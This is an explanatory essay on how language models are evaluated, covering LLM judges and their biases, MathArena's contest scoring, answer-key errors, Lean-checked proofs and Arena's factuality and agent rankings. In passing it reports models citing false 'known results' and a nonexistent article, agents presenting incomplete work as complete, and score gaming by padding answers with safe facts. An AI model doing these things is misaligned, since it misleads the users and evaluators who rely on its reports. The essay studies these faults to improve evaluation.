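Some questions have a right answer that is too long for a program to match against an answer key. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) includes finance questions of this kind, such as one asking for a comparison of three ways to report a company's stake in another. People labelled 1,200 model responses as correct or incorrect, and the researchers compared LLM judges' verdicts with these labels. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper, judges did poorly on questions they could not answer. Giving them good reference answers written by people greatly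 improved their agreement with the human labels and reduced their preference for their own answers.

The reference has to be correct, but a judge's own solution may be wrong. If it is, using it as the reference will favor every answer that makes the same mistake.

A high overall score can hide this weakness. Suppose a judge can answer four-fifths of a test's questions and grades those with 95% accuracy, but the rest with only 60%. Its overall accuracy is 88%. But the leading models probably all get the easy questions right, so their ranking depends mostly on the hard ones. Professional exams can be difficult to grade for the same reason. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a model's marks on a qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber differed substantially from those of human examiners.

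### How persuasive errors reverse a ranking

A judge can make two kinds of mistake: failing a correct answer and passing a wrong one. Let *p* be a model's true accuracy, *s* the share of its correct answers that the judge passes, and *f* the share of its wrong answers that the judge passes. Then

observed pass rate = *p* · *s* + (1 − *p*) · *f*.

As with random errors in pairwise verdicts, the ranking stays correct if *s* and *f* are the same for every model and *s* is larger than *f*. It can be wrong when one model's errors are more convincing than another's, as in this invented example.

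| | True accuracy (*p*) | Correct answers passed (*s*) | Wrong answers passed (*f*) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 95% | 10% | 61% |
| Model B | 50% | 95% | 40% | 67.5% |

For every 100 answers from model A, the judge passes 57 of the 60 correct ones and 4 of the 40 wrong ones, for a score of 61%. For every 100 from model B, it passes 47.5 of the 50 correct ones and 20 of the 50 wrong ones, for a score of 67.5%. Model B scores higher although model A is 10 points more accurate. If the judge had passed only 10% of B's wrong answers, B would have scored 52.5%. B overtakes A once the judge passes more than 27% of B's wrong answers.

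This judge is right about 93% of A's answers and 77.5% of B's, a difference that its overall accuracy of 85% hides.

The judge's error rates can plausibly differ this much between models because its verdicts depend on how answers are presented. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a study in which researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University changed how answers looked and had models judge them again. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed 39.4% of GPT-4o's choices, and changing their length reversed 36.6%. Some of those reversals may have been reasonable, since a list can be clearer, but a judge this sensitive to form may well accept more wrong answers from a model that writes in the form the judge tends to choose.

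### Preference for their own answers

A judge may also favour its own answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and that the gap was 25% for an early Claude model, while GPT-3.5 showed no such preference. They had too little data to draw a firm conclusion.

Arena (2026) returned to the question in *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, published on 30 September, and found that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. At that ratio, a model whose answers won 40% of people's votes would give itself 68%. Comparing judges with people is a sensible way to account for the possibility that a judge's answers really are more appealing. It is less suitable for questions of fact, because a judge could also disagree with voters by recognising that its own answer was correct and the popular one was wrong.

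Questions with known answers can show whether a judge model prefers its own answers because they are better or only because they are its own. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used such questions and found that stronger models' preference for their own answers was mostly legitimate, because those answers were better. The preference did harm when the judge's own answer was wrong.

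Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even the harmful cases may not involve favouritism. A judge that cannot solve a problem may choose a wrong answer regardless of its source. After they controlled for the quality of the judge, only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant.

This is a strong objection to calling the judges biased, but it does not justify letting them grade themselves. A judge's wrong answers are all to questions it failed to solve, while another model's wrong answers include some to questions the judge can solve, and it is more likely to reject those. The judge will therefore tend to pass a larger share of its own errors than of another model's (a higher *f* in the formula), even if it has no preference for its own work.

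Better models may not solve the problem of self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models, by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less prone to self-preference and sometimes more so. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators in seven languages, and found self-preference in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a model from its own family. Self-preference was strongest in ratings of overall quality and naturalness, so it may matter less for judgements of truth.

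In that study, a majority vote of the five best judges matched people's choices slightly less well than the single best judge did. The judges' explanations were a poor check on their verdicts, because the judges gave supporting reasons even when people disagreed with the verdict. A coherent explanation shows that the verdict follows from the judge's reasoning, but that reasoning may be mistaken.

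### Verdicts that change with the language

A correct answer stays correct in translation, so a judge should give the same verdict in any language it understands. Yin (2026) tested this in *Does the Judge Prefer English?* with 419 pairs of answers in which one objectively follows the instruction better. A language model, told to preserve all mistakes, translated every pair into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Four inexpensive models then judged each version. In the accuracy figures below, a tie counts as half right.

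| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8% | 72.8% | 14.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9% | 74.3% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5% | 87.8% | 11.1% |

The drop in accuracy understates the instability, because some verdicts changed from wrong to right. For GPT-4.1 Mini, about 10% of verdicts changed from right to wrong and about 4% from wrong to right. Faulty translations may explain a few of the changes, but when Yin left out 19 pairs with suspicious translations, 9.1% to 13.8% of verdicts still changed across the Chinese and mixed versions.

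The judges were less accurate outside English, and a simple preference for English does not explain this. When they compared a good answer with its Chinese translation, they called a tie in 82% to 98% of cases and chose the Chinese version in most of the rest. If a model scores lower in Chinese than in English on a benchmark that uses such a judge, the difference may therefore come partly from the judge.

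### Matching answers to a key

LLM judges are much more dependable when they have the correct answer. They then only have to decide whether two answers, such as "one half" and "0.5", mean the same thing. White and colleagues, who otherwise avoid LLM judges, accept that a judge with access to the correct answer can grade responses.

JudgeBench relied on a model in this role. The programs that marked GPT-4o's answers had rejected some correct ones because of their format, so Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini check the answers as well, and removed every answer on which it disagreed with the program. They inspected the disagreements by hand and found that format errors had caused them. GPT-4o mini scored only 50% when it judged the finished pairs without a key, so even a weak judge can be useful if it is given the correct answer. But because the researchers inspected only the disagreements,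 they would not have noticed a mistake that the program and the model shared.

A stronger judge can also judge more accurately without an answer key. On the 42 programming pairs in JudgeBench, GPT-4o was right about 60% of the time, while o3-mini at its highest reasoning effort was right every time. Some problems, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to solve, so a judge may be reliable on them even if it could not have solved them.

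### Correcting a judge with verified labels

When questions have no answer key, experts can check a sample of the answers and use the results to correct the judge. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google published advice on auditing LLM judges in October 2026 because they can miss incorrect answers and favour long ones.

If the experts' sample reveals *s* and *f*, the formula can be turned around:

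*p* = (observed pass rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

For model A in the example, this gives (0.61 − 0.10) / 0.85, or 60%, and for model B it gives (0.675 − 0.40) / 0.55, or 50%. Both are correct, but the calculation needs a separate *f* for each model. If the experts had calculated a single *f* from equal numbers of answers from the two models, they would have found that the judge passed 26.7% of all wrong answers. The corrected scores would then be about 50% for A and 60% for B, which ranks the models in the wrong order.

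*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses these two rates to estimate a model's accuracy and allows them to differ between kinds of answer. According to the paper, most evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as correct or rely on rough corrections, such as averaging over several prompts.

A simpler method is to measure the error in the judge's score on a sample and subtract it. Suppose the judge passes 67.5% of 10,000 answers from model B. Experts check a random 200 of them and find that 100 are correct, while the judge had passed 135. The judge's pass rate was 17.5 percentage points too high, so the corrected score is 50%. If the sample is random, this removes the bias on average, whatever caused it.

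The 200 checked answers would have given an unbiased estimate without the judge, but the judge makes the estimate more precise. For model A, the judge's verdicts cut the standard error from 3.5 percentage points to 1.9, as much as checking almost 500 more answers would have done. The judge saves the least work on model B, whose answers mislead it most often. Its verdicts cut the standard error there only from 3.5 points to 3.1, which would have taken fewer than 60 extra checked answers.

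The experts also have to reach their own verdicts before they see the judge's. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who see a machine's assessment first usually agree with it, even when it is wrong, and especially when they are short of time. The experts' labels would then repeat the judge's errors instead of correcting them.

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of verified labels needed by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 expert labels without a judge would still need at least 500 with such a judge.

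Such a judge can add little even when most of its verdicts are right. If a new model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that passes every answer unread will be right 90% of the time, but its verdicts will contain no information about which answers are wrong. Developers testing a new model often face this problem, because the model may be better than any judge they have. In the researchers' experiments, the savings were even smaller than the theoretical limit.

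## Competition answers and the limits of an answer key

To correct a judge, experts have to check answers one at a time. The organisers of a mathematics contest have already done this work, because they solve every problem before the contest. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. If the answer is 204 and a model replies 205, the model is wrong, even if every reader prefers its explanation.

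A wrong answer can also be by far the most common one. MathArena, an evaluation site run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, asked models about networks of points joined by arrows, with at most four arrows at each point and at most one between any two points. The question was what share of the points must be removed, in the worst case, to leave no closed loop of arrows. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report that 89.6% of attempts gave 2/5. The correct answer is 3/7, which is slightly more. One network of seven points still contains a loop whichever two points are removed, and this disproves 2/5 regardless of how many people or models favour it.

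### How MathArena scores a contest

Despite its name, MathArena takes no votes. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, describe its procedure for contests with numerical answers:

1. When a contest takes place, the researchers copy its problems and check the text by hand.
2. Each model answers every question four times, using the settings its developer recommends, and puts its final answer in a marked box.
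3. A program extracts the answer, turns it into a mathematical expression and tests whether it equals the official answer.
4. An LLM judge also compares the two answers, and the researchers inspect every case where it disagrees with the program.
5. The model's score is its average over all questions and runs. The leaderboard marks any model released after the contest, since it could have trained on the questions.

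In 2025 the researchers applied this to four contests with 130 problems in total. GPT-5 came first with 91.3%, followed by Grok 4 Fast with 90.6% and Grok 4 with 90.4%. On the AIME, GPT-5 scored 95%, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of human contestants.

### Luck on a short exam

The AIME has only 30 questions a year. Suppose a model would answer 80% of all such questions correctly. Its score on 30 of them has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or 7.3 percentage points. About 95% of the time it will score between 66% and 94%, so two equally good models could easily get 73% and 87%.

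Repeated runs remove only part of this error. A model may solve a question on one attempt and fail it on the next, and averaging over four attempts evens out that variation. But averaging doesn't remove the error that comes from which 30 questions the organisers chose. If a model always solves 24 of them and always fails the other six, its score will be the same after four hundred runs as after one.

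Most models fall between these extremes. A model might, for example, always solve 60% of such questions and solve the other 40% half the time, again averaging 80%.

| Runs per question | Standard error, same 30 questions | Standard error, 30 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 points | 7.3 points |
| 4 | 2.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.5 points |

Balunovic and colleagues calculate their margins of error as if every run were a separate question. For 30 questions and four runs, this gives √(0.16 / 120), or 3.7 points. In the example, that margin is too large for predicting the model's score on the same questions in another run, and too small for predicting its score on next year's questions.

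The researchers also collected 100 solutions per problem from several models and found that four-run averages varied little, but this tests only chance variation between runs. The choice of questions seems to matter less than one might fear, since the rankings from the AIME and two university-run contests, HMMT and CMIMC, correlated with one another at more than 0.8.

Comparing two models is easier than measuring one, because both answer the same questions and an unusually hard exam lowers both scores. MathArena therefore compares models question by question. On average across the four contests, this method placed GPT-5 between first and fourth, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 12th and 17th.

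### Questions that models have seen before

A correct answer shows mathematical ability only if the model worked it out. Solutions to old contests are widely available online, and models train on much of the internet. To look for memorisation, Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. One exam may have been harder than the other, so they measured the models against each year's human contestants. Without memorisation, a model should have matched roughly the same percentile of contestants in both years.

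Many models exceeded that on the older paper, often by 10 to 20 points, and QwQ-Preview-32B by about 40. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less famous contest whose problems are less likely to be in training data.

Models are less likely to have seen the problems in a new competition, but some of those problems resemble older ones. The researchers found similar versions online of eight of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 and one of the 30 from HMMT. These problems were mostly easy and had little effect on the overall results.

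Another defence is to keep the questions secret. FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, has hundreds of original problems, most of which would take a specialist several hours or more. But secrecy can give one developer an advantage. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and has the solutions to all but 50. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI trained on them, and rival developers do not have the same access.

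### Errors in the key

Scoring against a key assumes that the key is right. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, re-examined 5,700 MMLU questions and estimated that about 6.5% of the benchmark contains errors. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they examined. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields.

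Expert review does not reliably catch such errors. Mathematicians wrote and reviewed the FrontierMath problems, and after rechecking a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about one in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original 350. An error is easy to miss in a solution that takes days to work through, so the reviewers faced much the same difficulty as voters do with a complex formula.

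Selecting hard questions raises the share that are faulty. To build a set called Apex, MathArena's researchers collected contest problems that the best models of August 2025 could not solve. At a late stage they had 24, and closer checking showed that half were faulty. A high share of faulty problems is to be expected. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate problems have a wrong key, and models solve 97% of the sound ones. About 28 sound problems will remain unsolved, along with all 50 faulty ones, so nearly two-thirds of the unsolved problems will seem hard only because their keys are wrong.

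Even an answer key based on published research can be wrong. On one recent MathArena question, whenever GPT-6.1 Sol misjudged whether a statement was true, its answer relied on a 1996 theorem. A new paper had just given a counterexample to that theorem. A year earlier, the same answers would have matched a key based on the published literature.

These are serious faults, but a wrong key, unlike a mistaken vote, can be shown to be wrong. Once a mathematician finds the error, Epoch AI can correct the problem and re-mark every model's answer. Until then, all the models that solved the problem usually lose the same mark, which lowers their scores more than it changes their ranking. A model that has memorised the wrong answer is an exception, since it gains a mark that better models lose.

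### When the exam becomes too easy

By 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 97% on both the AIME and HMMT, and MathArena had retired both exams. At that level, a 30-question exam can no longer separate the best models. If two models have true accuracies of 97% and 99% and their results are independent, an exam would need about 390 questions for the difference to reach two standard errors.

Scores on FrontierMath also rose, reaching 94% by September, according to Benjamin Todd's comparison of forecasts with results, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd had predicted 32% for the end of the year.

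MathArena now draws its questions from new research papers instead. Its three current tests are:

- ArXivMath, which asks for a final answer. In August 2026, 25 of its 57 questions came from papers that had settled an open problem.
- BrokenArXiv, which asks the model to prove a statement that a new paper has shown to be false.
- ArXivLean, which asks for a proof that a computer can check.

For ArXivMath, a language model finds suitable papers and drafts the questions, and a person reviews them. Since August, a language model has also compared the final answers with the key. Its verdicts matched the established ones on 99.65% of responses from all earlier editions.

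| Model | ArXivMath, October 2026 | BrokenArXiv, October 2026 | ArXivLean, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% | 39.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% | 17.0% |

The models rank differently on each test, although taste plays almost no part in any of the tests. Some of the gaps are small, such as the one on ArXivLean, where Opus solved only six more of the 53 problems than Sol and their margins of error overlap. But the gap between Gemini and Kimi is large, and which one leads depends on the test. Gemini is far better at finding answers, while Kimi is better at not claiming to have proved something false.

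BrokenArXiv gives three points for saying that the statement is false, two for admitting failure or openly changing the statement, one for quietly proving something else, and none for claiming to have proved the original statement. A model that always declined to answer would therefore score 67%, more than either Gemini or Kimi. The test is also easy to mark. Research-level proofs are difficult to check, but nobody has to check these, because any proof of a false statement must be wrong.

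A cautious model could do well on BrokenArXiv by refusing everything, so Dekoninck and colleagues also gave Sol the true versions of the September statements. Sol claimed a full proof in 66% of its responses to the true statements and 2% of its responses to the false ones.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) goes further by using no answer key. Its benchmark consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026. The AI must prove or disprove each conjecture in a form that a computer can check. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). People and AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI (2026), so this test may not stay hard for long either.

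### What a contest score measures

Even with a correct answer key, a contest may be a poor sample of mathematical ability. Bean and colleagues found that 27% of the benchmarks they reviewed used questions that were convenient to collect rather than questions chosen to represent the ability being tested.

Bean and colleagues use the AIME as an example. Contestants may not use calculators, so the organisers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on such problems is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle large or awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the ability they want to measure, sample tasks that represent it, and examine the errors models make. They also recommend using statistical tests to compare models, which only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed had done.

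Test conditions can also distort a score. On Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming problems, MathArena at first let models run code up to 20 times per problem. That was enough for the models of September 2025, but some later ones kept reaching the limit. When MathArena raised it to 200, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. Although the original test treated every model alike and marked every answer correctly, it measured whether models could solve the problems within 20 code runs, a limit few users would care about.

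### Right answers without valid reasons

In the question about networks, about one attempt in ten gave the correct answer of 3/7. In these attempts, the models found a network in which three of seven points must be removed, which proves the share can be that high, but none validly proved that it can't be higher. Two Gemini models cited "known results" that were incorrect, and one named an article that does not exist. Under the answer key, all these attempts received full marks.

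A model is unlikely to guess the right number from a thousand possible answers, but it can often reach it by working out a few small cases and assuming that the pattern continues. That may be enough for someone who only needs the number, but mathematicians need to know that the result always holds.

Proof contests test this directly. In the United States of America Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants write out full arguments, each worth up to seven points. For MathArena, expert graders marked language models' proofs for the 2025 problems. On the USAMO, the best model released before the contest scored just under 5%. By the IMO in July, models scored higher, but still far below their results on final-answer contests. The percentages below come from Balunovic and colleagues, and those for the IMO are shares of its 42 points.

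| Model | Four final-answer contests | IMO 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.3% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 32% |
| Grok 4 | 90.4% | 12% |

The IMO is harder than the other contests, which explains some of the drop but not why Grok 4 fell from near the top to well below Gemini. Many of Grok 4's responses contained little more than a final answer, which loses no points when a program checks only the boxed answer.

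The IMO scores also made the models look better than their typical proofs would. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and chose the best by judging them against each other in a knockout tournament. One grader who sampled the unfiltered proofs estimated that they would have scored below 10%. The grader also noticed that some of the rejected proofs contained more factual errors than the chosen ones but read more coherently, so a voter who went by readability might have picked them.

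MathArena could test only models it had access to. Epoch AI notes that some unreleased models reached scores equivalent to a gold medal at the same IMO, and Google's Deep Think solved every problem except the last.

Released models caught up within a year. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.5 scored 98%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 86% on the 2025 Putnam, the leading math contest for American undergraduates, using a system that had it check and revise its own proofs. That score would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

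### Marking a proof and preferring one

Although people marked these proofs, grading a proof is a different task from voting for a preferred answer. For the 2025 contests, MathArena's experts first wrote a marking scheme that assigned points to each step towards a solution. Two of them then marked each proof independently, without knowing which model had written it, and gave reasons for the score. If one deducts three points for an unproved claim and the other does not, they can settle the disagreement by checking whether the proof contains the missing argument. Two voters who prefer different retirement speeches have no comparable way to settle theirs.

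The scheme does involve some judgement. A proof's completeness is a matter of fact, but markers need a convention to decide whether a promising first step deserves one point or two. When the researchers marked the 2026 USAMO with a panel of language models and then reviewed the results, they found that small ambiguities in the schemes were a major cause of wrong marks. Their review was incomplete, because they relied on the panel to have found every error in the pages of algebra produced for two geometry problems.

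The Putnam results had a stronger check, because the contest's own graders marked the proofs with the scheme they had used for the students. They knew that an AI had written the proofs, but not which AI. The graders for another university contest, Hungary's Miklós Schweitzer, did not know that the proofs they marked came from an AI.

Graders can still have preferences about proofs if they record them separately from the marks. The USAMO reviewers consistently found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow, and often found one Qwen model's proofs too short and GLM 5's too wordy. Readability and length did not affect the marks, except where a short proof left out a necessary step.

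### Proofs that a computer can check

Marking by experts is slow, and experts make mistakes. A formal proof avoids both problems by including every logical step, down to the foundations of mathematics. Hales (2026) points out in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that there are usually far too many steps for a person to check, so a computer checks them. In Lean, one of the languages designed for this, an author writes a theorem's statement and proof as code. A program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules.

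On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

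*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct by the next day, although it was too long for anyone to have read overnight. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.

| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
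| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | Two independent programs compared the statement with Mathlib's |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it |

The independent checkers matter because a kernel is a program and can have bugs, as Lean's did earlier in 2026. Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist, ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). He confirmed that all 175,187 files compile and that the proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axioms need checking because an author can add others, and a proof that assumed its own conclusion would also compile.

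Computers can answer the last three questions. The first needs people, because a computer can check what a statement implies but not what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The post's two-line Lean version looks right and compiles. But Lean counts zero among the natural numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false.

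People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If someone wrote Fermat's theorem for values of *n* that are both at least 3 and at most 2, Lean would accept a very short proof because no such values exist, and that proof would be valid but establish nothing about the actual theorem.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its formal statement is short and uses definitions already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) also reported the statement well before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's argument. Other theorems are harder to state. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formally proved, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library written by AI. Xena's author had not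 met anyone who claimed to have checked all of these definitions carefully, and considered the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement was right.

Readers can also misunderstand what a formal proof covers. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's lesser results. OpenAI had not said otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code might have assumed that a computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

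A proof can also pass formal checking without anybody understanding it. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to Alpöge's argument with the help of several AI models. Its second version is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it does not fully prove. Mathematicians can be certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true before they can explain why. When competing explanations appear, it will be reasonable to ask which one they prefer.

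## Combining human judgement with checked facts

Many chatbot answers contain facts that a reader could look up, although nobody can check most answers as completely as a computer checks a Lean proof. An answer about visas might give a fee and a deadline, which are either right or wrong, but it should also be clear and suit the traveller's circumstances. In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that combines users' votes with a check of the claims in the answers.

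### How Arena scores factuality

Arena calls its checked comparisons "factuality battles" and produces them in four steps:

1. It selects ordinary battles at random.
2. It splits both answers into single claims and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to verify on the web. The US president's age qualifies, but whether the president is doing a good job does not.
3. Several search agents, which are AI programs that look for evidence online, estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims with verified labels.
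4. It averages the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins, and a wider gap counts as a more decisive win.

The size of the win comes from a logistic function:

A's share of the win = logistic((*t*₁ − *t*₂) / *T*)

Here *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the average probabilities for answers A and B, and *T* is a constant. Arena chose *T* so that the results of factuality battles vary as much as users' votes do. If *T* were 0.1, averages of 0.95 and 0.85 would give A 73% of the win.

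Arena has separate rules for answers without checkable claims. If only one answer makes such claims, that answer ties if they are true on the whole and loses if they are false on the whole. If neither answer makes any, Arena uses only the vote. A model that refused every request would therefore never lose a factuality battle, and Arena relies on users' votes to keep it from ranking highly.

By the launch, Arena had labelled over two million claims.

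| | Text battles | Search battles |
|---|---|---|
| Battles sampled | About 130,000 | About 40,000 |
| Claims labelled | Over 1.3 million | Over 700,000 |
| Battles with a checkable claim | 76% | 88% |
| Average claims per answer | 5 | Nearly 10 |
| Claims rated true | 87% | 89% |

An error rate of 13% per claim adds up over a whole answer. If errors were independent, half of text answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim, as would about two-thirds of search answers with ten. Errors probably cluster in the same answers, which would lower both figures. Models were largely accurate on mathematics and least accurate on legal and government questions.

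### One ranking from two kinds of battle

Arena combines the two kinds of battle in what it calls a composite Bradley–Terry model. It looks for the ratings that minimise

(1 − *w*) × (misfit to the votes) + *w* × (misfit to the factuality battles),

plus a small term that discourages extreme ratings. The misfit is larger when the ratings make the observed results less probable. The weight *w* is 25% by default. At 0% the ranking depends only on votes, and at 100% only on factuality.

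Suppose model A is livelier but less careful than model B, and wins 55% of the votes between them but only 30% of the factuality battles. If these are the only two models, and the fitting error is averaged separately over the votes and the factuality battles, the best-fitting rating gap predicts a win rate for A equal to the weighted average of the two shares. With the default weights of 0.75 for votes and 0.25 for factuality, this is 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 30%, or 48.75%, so B is rated higher.

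| Weight of factuality | A's combined share | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 35 |
| 10% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 25% | 48.75% | −9 |
| 50% | 42.5% | −53 |
| 100% | 30% | −147 |

The two models are level at a weight of 20%.

On the real leaderboard, most of the models voters liked best lost points as the weight rose. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models generally gained or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Newer models were not always more accurate. For example, the Gemini 2.5 series was still Google's most factual. OpenAI was the only company whose flagship models had steadily improved in both factuality and popularity.

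Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality across all the models. This is compatible with the correlations of 0.75 and 0.93 between Arena scores and test indices, because a test index measures whether a model can solve set problems, while factuality measures how many of the claims it makes are true. A very capable model can do badly on factuality by adding uncertain details.

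### What the checkers can miss

Factuality scoring checks answers for errors directly, while style control adjusts for features that may distract voters from those errors. Arena argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts. The experiments by Findeis and colleagues give this some support, since a system that looked up each claim chose the more accurate answer slightly more often than people did.

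Arena's adjustment of the probabilities is meant to calibrate them, so that about 80% of the claims rated at 0.8 are true. But a calibrated checker can still be useless. Since 87% of the text claims were true, a checker that gave every claim a probability of 0.87 would be perfectly calibrated, but every battle in which both answers made claims would end in a tie. Like LLM judges, the checkers also have to tell true claims from false ones equally well for every model. Arena's announcement gives no error rates for the checkers, overall or by model.

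Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines factuality as being true according to credible sources on the internet. Such sources can be wrong, as with the 1996 theorem that misled GPT-6.1 Sol. The definition also excludes claims about the conversation itself. If a model ran no tests but says they all passed, no website can show that the claim is false. The wrong price of $44 for the jacket might also go undetected, since no web page lists what that shopper should pay. The score also doesn't account for important facts that an answer leaves out.

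Averaging also lets true claims offset a false one. An answer with one false claim in five scores about 80%, and adding five obvious truths raises the score to 90% without removing the error. A wrong drug dose lowers the score no more than a wrong birthday does. Developers who trained for this score could raise it by padding answers with safe facts.

### Why the weight is a value judgement

Arena says it chose 25% to stop inaccurate models from ranking highly while still respecting what people prefer. It calls its fact-checking "very pedantic" and compares a long, helpful answer that is 90% true with a very short one that is entirely true. Arena thinks people would prefer the short answer only when the stakes are extremely high.

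More data would make the votes and the factuality scores more precise, but it could not show that 25% is the right weight for factuality. A patient asking about a drug dose should want a much higher weight than a novelist looking for plot ideas. The effect of the weight also depends on *T*. With a smaller *T*, the same difference in accuracy would count as a more decisive win, so accuracy would matter more even if the weight stayed at 25%.

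At launch, users could switch the factuality adjustment on or off but could not change its weight. However, Arena published charts of how models' scores change with the weight. These are more useful than a single combined ranking because they show whether a model leads at every weight or only at the one Arena chose.

### What agents' records add

Some models also work as agents, which carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and leave a record of what they did. Users of Arena's Agent Mode set 160,480 tasks in one week, most often writing code. Arena's original Agent Arena leaderboard measured five signals from sessions with a single agent. Arena does not ask Agent Mode users to choose between two answers.

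| Signal | What it records | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user finally approves or disapproves of the work | User's judgement |
| Praise versus complaint | Whether praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages | User's judgement |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it | User's judgement |
| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needs after one fails through its own fault | Observed event |
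| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent calls a tool that does not exist | Observed event |

Observed events, such as error messages, don't depend on whether the user is pleased or even notices them. But a program can run without an error message and still calculate the wrong total. User approval covers the finished work, but only as far as the user can judge it. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, and a user who believes them may press "approve".

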